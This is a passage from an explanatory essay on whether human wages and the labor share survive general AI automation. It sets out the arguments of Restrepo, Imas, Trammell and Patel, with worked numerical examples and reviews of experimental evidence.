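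Restrepo also shows that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient market they can't collectively earn less by working in the AI economy. But some workers could still lose heavily while others gain. The result also fails if production depends on scarce land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand those supplies, and that wages and land income together would rise in any case, though workers who rent would not receive the land income.

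Fortune (2026) described the paper as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that people may keep doing much of today's work while compute goes to projects like fusion energy. Even then, the ceiling on wages would apply.

The labor share collapses only if machines can take over every bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model by making physical tasks harder to automate than mental ones, and finds that the labor share can stay above zero. In Restrepo's version, tasks that are very hard but possible to automate would only delay the fall, so this more hopeful result requires some essential physical work that people keep doing no matter how much compute there is.

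The model also gives no dates. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers have a peak capacity of about 10²¹ operations per second, equal to between a thousand and a hundred thousand human brains. Wages could therefore remain a large share of income for a long time, unless AI can do a person's work with far less computation than a brain uses, which may well be possible.

### The objection about speed

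Even if people get the new jobs, they may get them too late. American farms employed nearly 12 million workers in 1910 and about 6 million in 1960, according to Willmore, so they lost an average of about 1 percent of the 1910 workforce each year. If a working life lasts 40 years, about 2.5 percent of workers retire annually, so an occupation can shrink by 2.5 percent a year without pushing anyone out, as long as enough young people choose other work. Many farm workers had to leave in mid-career, but much of the adjustment could happen between generations.

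If an occupation halved in five years instead, only an eighth of the original workforce would retire in that time. Another three-eighths would have to change occupations mid-career, even if employers hired no newcomers. Smith, despite his optimism, worries about this too. He imagines AI taking over medicine and then, ten years later, when medical schools have withered, becoming too valuable elsewhere to use on patients.

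The change may be slower than this, since companies take time to reorganize around a new technology. Restrepo finds that the pace also depends on what is holding automation back. If compute is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually as more of it becomes available, and wages move smoothly. If nobody yet knows how to automate a task, the change can come suddenly when somebody works it out. If that was a worker's last remaining task, their wage drops at once to the cost of the compute that can replace them. Until then they may earn a large premium for doing what machines can't, so high and rising pay doesn't mean a job is safe.

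## Whether people would still pay for work done by people

General automation limits wages to the cost of running a machine only where buyers don't care whether a person or a machine does the work. Where buyers prefer a person, a worker can charge more, which is why Altman's remark that people care about other people matters. Restrepo assumes that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, even in therapy. Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks that for many goods and services it could not, because customers are partly paying for the person. Two people can therefore agree about what machines will be able to do and still disagree about wages.

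### How cheap goods could raise demand for people

Imas opens *What will be scarce?* (2026) with Starbucks, which tried to run its stores with more automation and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. Imas takes this as a sign that customers want more than coffee, which machines have been able to make for years. But better seats don't require more baristas, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the staff.

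Imas argues that when AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people who already have enough food and clothing will spend the savings on status, exclusivity and the attention of other people. He calls the part of the economy that provides these the relational sector, where the value of a good or service depends partly on a person providing it. He counts teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and clergy in this sector, as well as artists and tailors.

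Relational services would also become more expensive compared with goods, because a therapist can't see many more patients per day, while a factory can produce far more. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. They usually treat it as a problem, since it pushes up the cost of schools and hospitals, but Imas thinks it would help keep people employed.

He doesn't expect demand for these services to run out soon, because much of it depends on how people compare themselves with others. He borrows the term "mimetic desire" from the French thinker René Girard, who held that people want things because other people want them. If so, a general rise in wealth can't satisfy everyone. Keynes made a similar point about relative needs.

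Imas cites American spending figures for 2022 as evidence. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He adds that relational sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Like the estimates of structural change, these figures measure what richer people buy, but not whether they want a human to provide it, because they have rarely been able to choose a machine instead.

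Imas accepts that the labor share may fall, and claims only that labor will remain a substantial part of the economy. He also thinks the argument fits rich countries best, since many poorer ones depend on producing commodities for rich ones. If rich countries automate that production at home, the poorer countries lose their customers. They can't easily switch to relational work for foreigners either, because work such as sitting with a patient has to be done in person.

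### What the experiments measured

Imas supports the claim about exclusivity with experiments in which people could spend real money. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) first offered 118 people in a laboratory the chance to bid on a custom T-shirt. Everyone could bid in some sessions, while in others the experimenter rolled a die in front of the group to decide who would be excluded. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could bid and $5 among the remaining bidders when some people were excluded. The average bid was nearly 50 percent higher with exclusion.

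In another of their experiments, 100 people online stated the most they would pay for a print of a painting by one of the researchers, both if everyone could buy it and if only 60 people, chosen at random, could. The median was $4 in the first case and $6 in the second, an increase of 50 percent. Willingness to pay roughly doubled in the laboratory, where people watched others lose their chance. Imas writes in his essay that it roughly doubled and that the participants were anonymous, but the anonymous participants were the ones online.

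A further experiment with 446 people suggests that bidders were paying for something that others wanted and couldn't have. When Imas and Madarász told participants that the others in their group wanted the print at least as much as they did, bids rose with the number of people who might be shut out. Exclusion made no significant difference to bids when the others wanted the print less.

None of these experiments compared a human maker with a machine. Exclusion raised the value of a T-shirt, which suggests that the owner of an automated factory could also profit from exclusivity by limiting production.

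Imas and Graelin Mandel ran a newer experiment to close this gap. People bid on art prints after reading how much AI had been involved in making them. According to Imas's essay, being the only copy rather than one of many added 44 percent to the value of human-made art and 21 percent to the value of AI-made art. He suggests that anything a machine made seems reproducible, however few copies exist. But he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in an experiment of this kind, going from one copy to 500 lowered the price of the human-made print a lot and made "no difference" to the AI-made one.

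If exclusivity adds nothing to the value of machine-made art, only human artists can charge extra for it. If it adds 21 percent, the owners of machines can too, though not as much. For example, if a print with many copies were worth $10 whoever made it, a unique one would be worth $14.40 from a person and $12.10 from a machine. Both accounts could be right if the 21 percent was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but Imas gives no sample size or margin of error with either account.

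Other researchers have found that people value a work less when they believe a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews studies in which participants rated the same paintings lower for beauty, profundity and worth when they were labeled as AI-made. In one exercise that Columbia Business School describes, people valued art with an AI label 62 percent less than art with a human label. But the human label raised a piece's value only when people could compare it with AI-labeled work, and not when AI went unmentioned. People therefore seem to mark down AI work more than they reward human work, though buyers in a market full of AI work might always have the comparison in mind.

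People's behavior doesn't always match their stated preferences. In a study described in Stuff (2025), researchers had ChatGPT write a short story and showed it to more than 650 people, some of whom believed a human had written it. People said they preferred human stories, but most spent as much time and money on the story when it was labeled as AI-written. A human maker seems to matter more for prints, perhaps because a print can be unique while a story is easy to copy. If so, the premium for human work would do little for people who write, compose or design things that sell in unlimited copies.

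The premium also depends on buyers knowing who did the work. Once machine output looks the same as human output, a seller can pass one off as the other. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that workers will need a trusted way to prove their work is human. It mentions Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI-generated submissions, as an early sign of a separate market for human art, though not yet as evidence that buyers will keep paying more. Nurses and waiters have less need for such proof because their patients and customers can see them.

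### Chess, taxis and doctors

Chess is the clearest case of people wanting humans to do something that machines do better. Programs have been stronger than every human player for years, but spectators still follow the human championships because they want to see what a person can do under pressure. A skill can therefore remain worth watching after it has lost all its productive value.

It doesn't show that the spectacle can employ many people. A few leading players can entertain the whole world, while millions of others play for nothing. Imas uses a similar example in *Someday we will all be artists*, asking whether anyone would pay $6,500 to hear an AI perform an album as good as one of Taylor Swift's. Probably nobody would, but the world needs very few stars like her. He also points out that painting flourished after photography was invented, although many portrait painters lost their livelihoods.

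Noah Smith points out, as a counterexample, that riders have paid more for a driverless car than for one with a driver. The higher price may partly reflect novelty or a sense of safety, but a driver also makes the ride worse for some passengers, who prefer to be alone. So a job that involves meeting customers is not automatically relational in Imas's sense. Caring about other people also needn't mean paying them, since people with more free time could get much of the company they want from friends and family.

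Imas told Patel that most relational jobs would be ordinary ones in which machines do nearly everything, so performers are the wrong comparison. A doctor might leave the paperwork and even the diagnosis to AI, but still give the patient the news and offer support. If patients pay more for that than for a fully automated appointment, Imas counts the job as relational.

The job might then pay much less. In his essay, Imas describes work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on what happens when automation removes only part of an occupation. Wages rise if it removes the simple tasks, because fewer people qualify for what is left, and fall if it removes the difficult ones, because more people can do the job. Doctors earn a lot largely because few people have their medical knowledge. Many more people can be kind to patients, so competition among them could hold wages down even if patients insist on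 a human being.

Preferences could also change. Patients who grow up with AI therapists may come to think they are better than human ones. Imas told Patel that evolution might favor people who still want human contact, since they are more likely to find a partner and have children. But natural selection takes many generations, so it would do little for therapists who are losing clients now.

### The economist in Mongolia

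Philip Trammell, head of economics at the AI research institute Epoch, agrees with Imas that some demand for human work could survive. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he calls goods that by their nature need a human provider "human-intrinsic". He thinks economists who expect the labor share to collapse are too quick to ignore these goods. But he thinks a collapse is more likely than not, because of what people will invent.

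He explained why to Patel by imagining an economist in Mongolia around 1400 who tries to predict how people will spend their money in a much richer world. The economist knows of horses, yogurt, yurts and singers. He reasons that people can use only so many horses and eat only so much yogurt, so they will spend nearly everything on singers. But people invented cars, telephones and thousands of other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed negligible.

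Like Altman's farmer, the economist cannot imagine what people will want later. Altman therefore expects new jobs, whereas Trammell's story suggests that people may come to want things that can be made without human workers. Workers prospered even though few became singers, because people made the cars and telephones. Trammell notes that no product has yet been completely automated, because people still work somewhere in the supply chain of every machine. Under general automation that would no longer be true, and new wants would help workers only if they were for work done by people.

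In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell also challenges the evidence from rich people's spending. He writes that the rich have bought more handmade goods and personal service than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet people are now hundreds of times richer and still spend almost nothing on human performers. Having more money while the available goods stay the same is different from living in a later period with new goods. A medieval lord's budget would have been a poor guide to how an ordinary American spends money in 2026, and a billionaire's budget today may be no better a guide to future spending.

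The example of singers favors Trammell's argument because recordings let one singer serve millions. Spending on teachers and nurses has held up far better, though only while machines couldn't do their work. Imas has a better reply about the decline of craftsmen, which is that most people used to be too poor to turn down a cheap factory shirt. Once shirts cost almost nothing, people may pay extra for a tailor, but new machine-made goods would compete for the same money.

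Suppose a country's yearly income is worth 100 units of machine-made goods, and its people spend 40 of them on human services. Automation then raises income to 1,000. If spending goes as Imas expects, people might spend 700 on human services, raising the share from 40 to 70 percent. If it goes as Trammell expects, they might spend 50 on human services and 950 on machine-made goods, many of them new. The share spent on human services would then fall to 5 percent, although the amount would still be a quarter larger than before.

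About the same number of people are available to provide services in both cases. If they give as many music lessons as before, the price of a lesson, measured in goods, rises to 17.5 times its old level in the first case and 1.25 times in the second. Teachers in the second case could buy somewhat more of everything that machines make, but the owners of machines could far outbid them for land.

The 50 units might also have to support more workers. Suppose all spending on human services becomes wages, and that before automation workers earned 40 units from services and 20 from making goods. Their total wages would have fallen from 60 units to 50, and the former factory workers would now have to earn their living in services. Restrepo's floor on total wages would rule out this fall, unless machines were using the land and energy that workers need to make goods in the old way.

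### Who would have the money

Patel imagines two economies side by side, one in which people serve each other and one in which machines build factories and do research. People spend part of their wages on machine-made goods, and that money doesn't return to the human economy on its own, because the machine economy has no demand for human baristas. Patel asks whether the human economy must therefore keep shrinking as a share of the whole.

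Not necessarily, because machines have owners, and the owners can spend their profits on human services. Suppose workers spend a share *h* of their income on human services and owners spend a share *k*, while everything else goes to machine-made goods or new machines. If workers earn *L* in total and owners earn *K*, then

*L* = *hL* + *kK*, so *L*/*K* = *k*/(1 − *h*)

If workers spend 30 percent of their income on human services and owners spend 10 percent, workers as a group earn a seventh as much as owners, and the labor share is 12.5 percent. The share stays there as long as both groups keep their spending habits, even though only 30 percent of workers' income comes back to workers. If owners spend only 1 percent on human services, the labor share falls to about 1.4 percent. Workers can't support one another by trading services alone, because they would run out of money without the owners'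 spending.

Patel doubts that the richest owners will spend enough on human services. He mentions that Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors and for dancers at his wife's birthday, but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, which fund data centers. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating machines will save more than those who do. In the long run, these savers could own most of the wealth, and almost none of their spending would go to human services.

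Imas replies that the return on new machines should fall as they become plentiful, which makes spending more attractive. He adds that the great industrialists of the past wanted admiration and spent money on things like libraries. Patel answers that their fortunes broke up partly because they died and left the money to heirs who managed it badly. Longer lives, or trusts that keep reinvesting, could prevent that. When Patel and Trammell suggest that a few such owners might be enough to dominate the economy, Imas says he has nothing to say about that.

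Wider ownership of machines would probably help workers, because one billionaire has time for only so many lessons and appointments, while ten thousand households with the same total wealth could use far more. So demand for relational work could depend on who owns the machines as well as what people want. Neither Altman's remark about human nature nor the experiments on art prints address ownership.

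Imas admits that economists lack the data to settle the dispute, and says they need a "Manhattan Project" to collect it. He would ask customers how much they would pay for a service provided entirely by machines, and how much for the same service with a person doing one part of it. Repeating this for many occupations would show which jobs are relational. It would also help to know whether the premium for human work grows with income, and what owners of capital buy as they get richer.

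Patel pointed out, and Imas agreed, that such surveys can't cover machine-made goods that don't exist yet. Imas told him that if these goods appear quickly enough and human services don't also become more varied, the labor share "goes to zero". That is a large concession, since Imas had written in his essay that it would not.

The market for computing gives some indirect evidence about how fast new uses appear. Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, even as the number of transistors has grown enormously. Trammell jokes that Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, means that the value of computation halves every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it. If the share spent on machine-made goods in general fell this way, more money would be left for human services. But Patel says that an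 H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since. He thinks this is because smarter models have made the chip more useful, which is an early sign in favor of Trammell's prediction.
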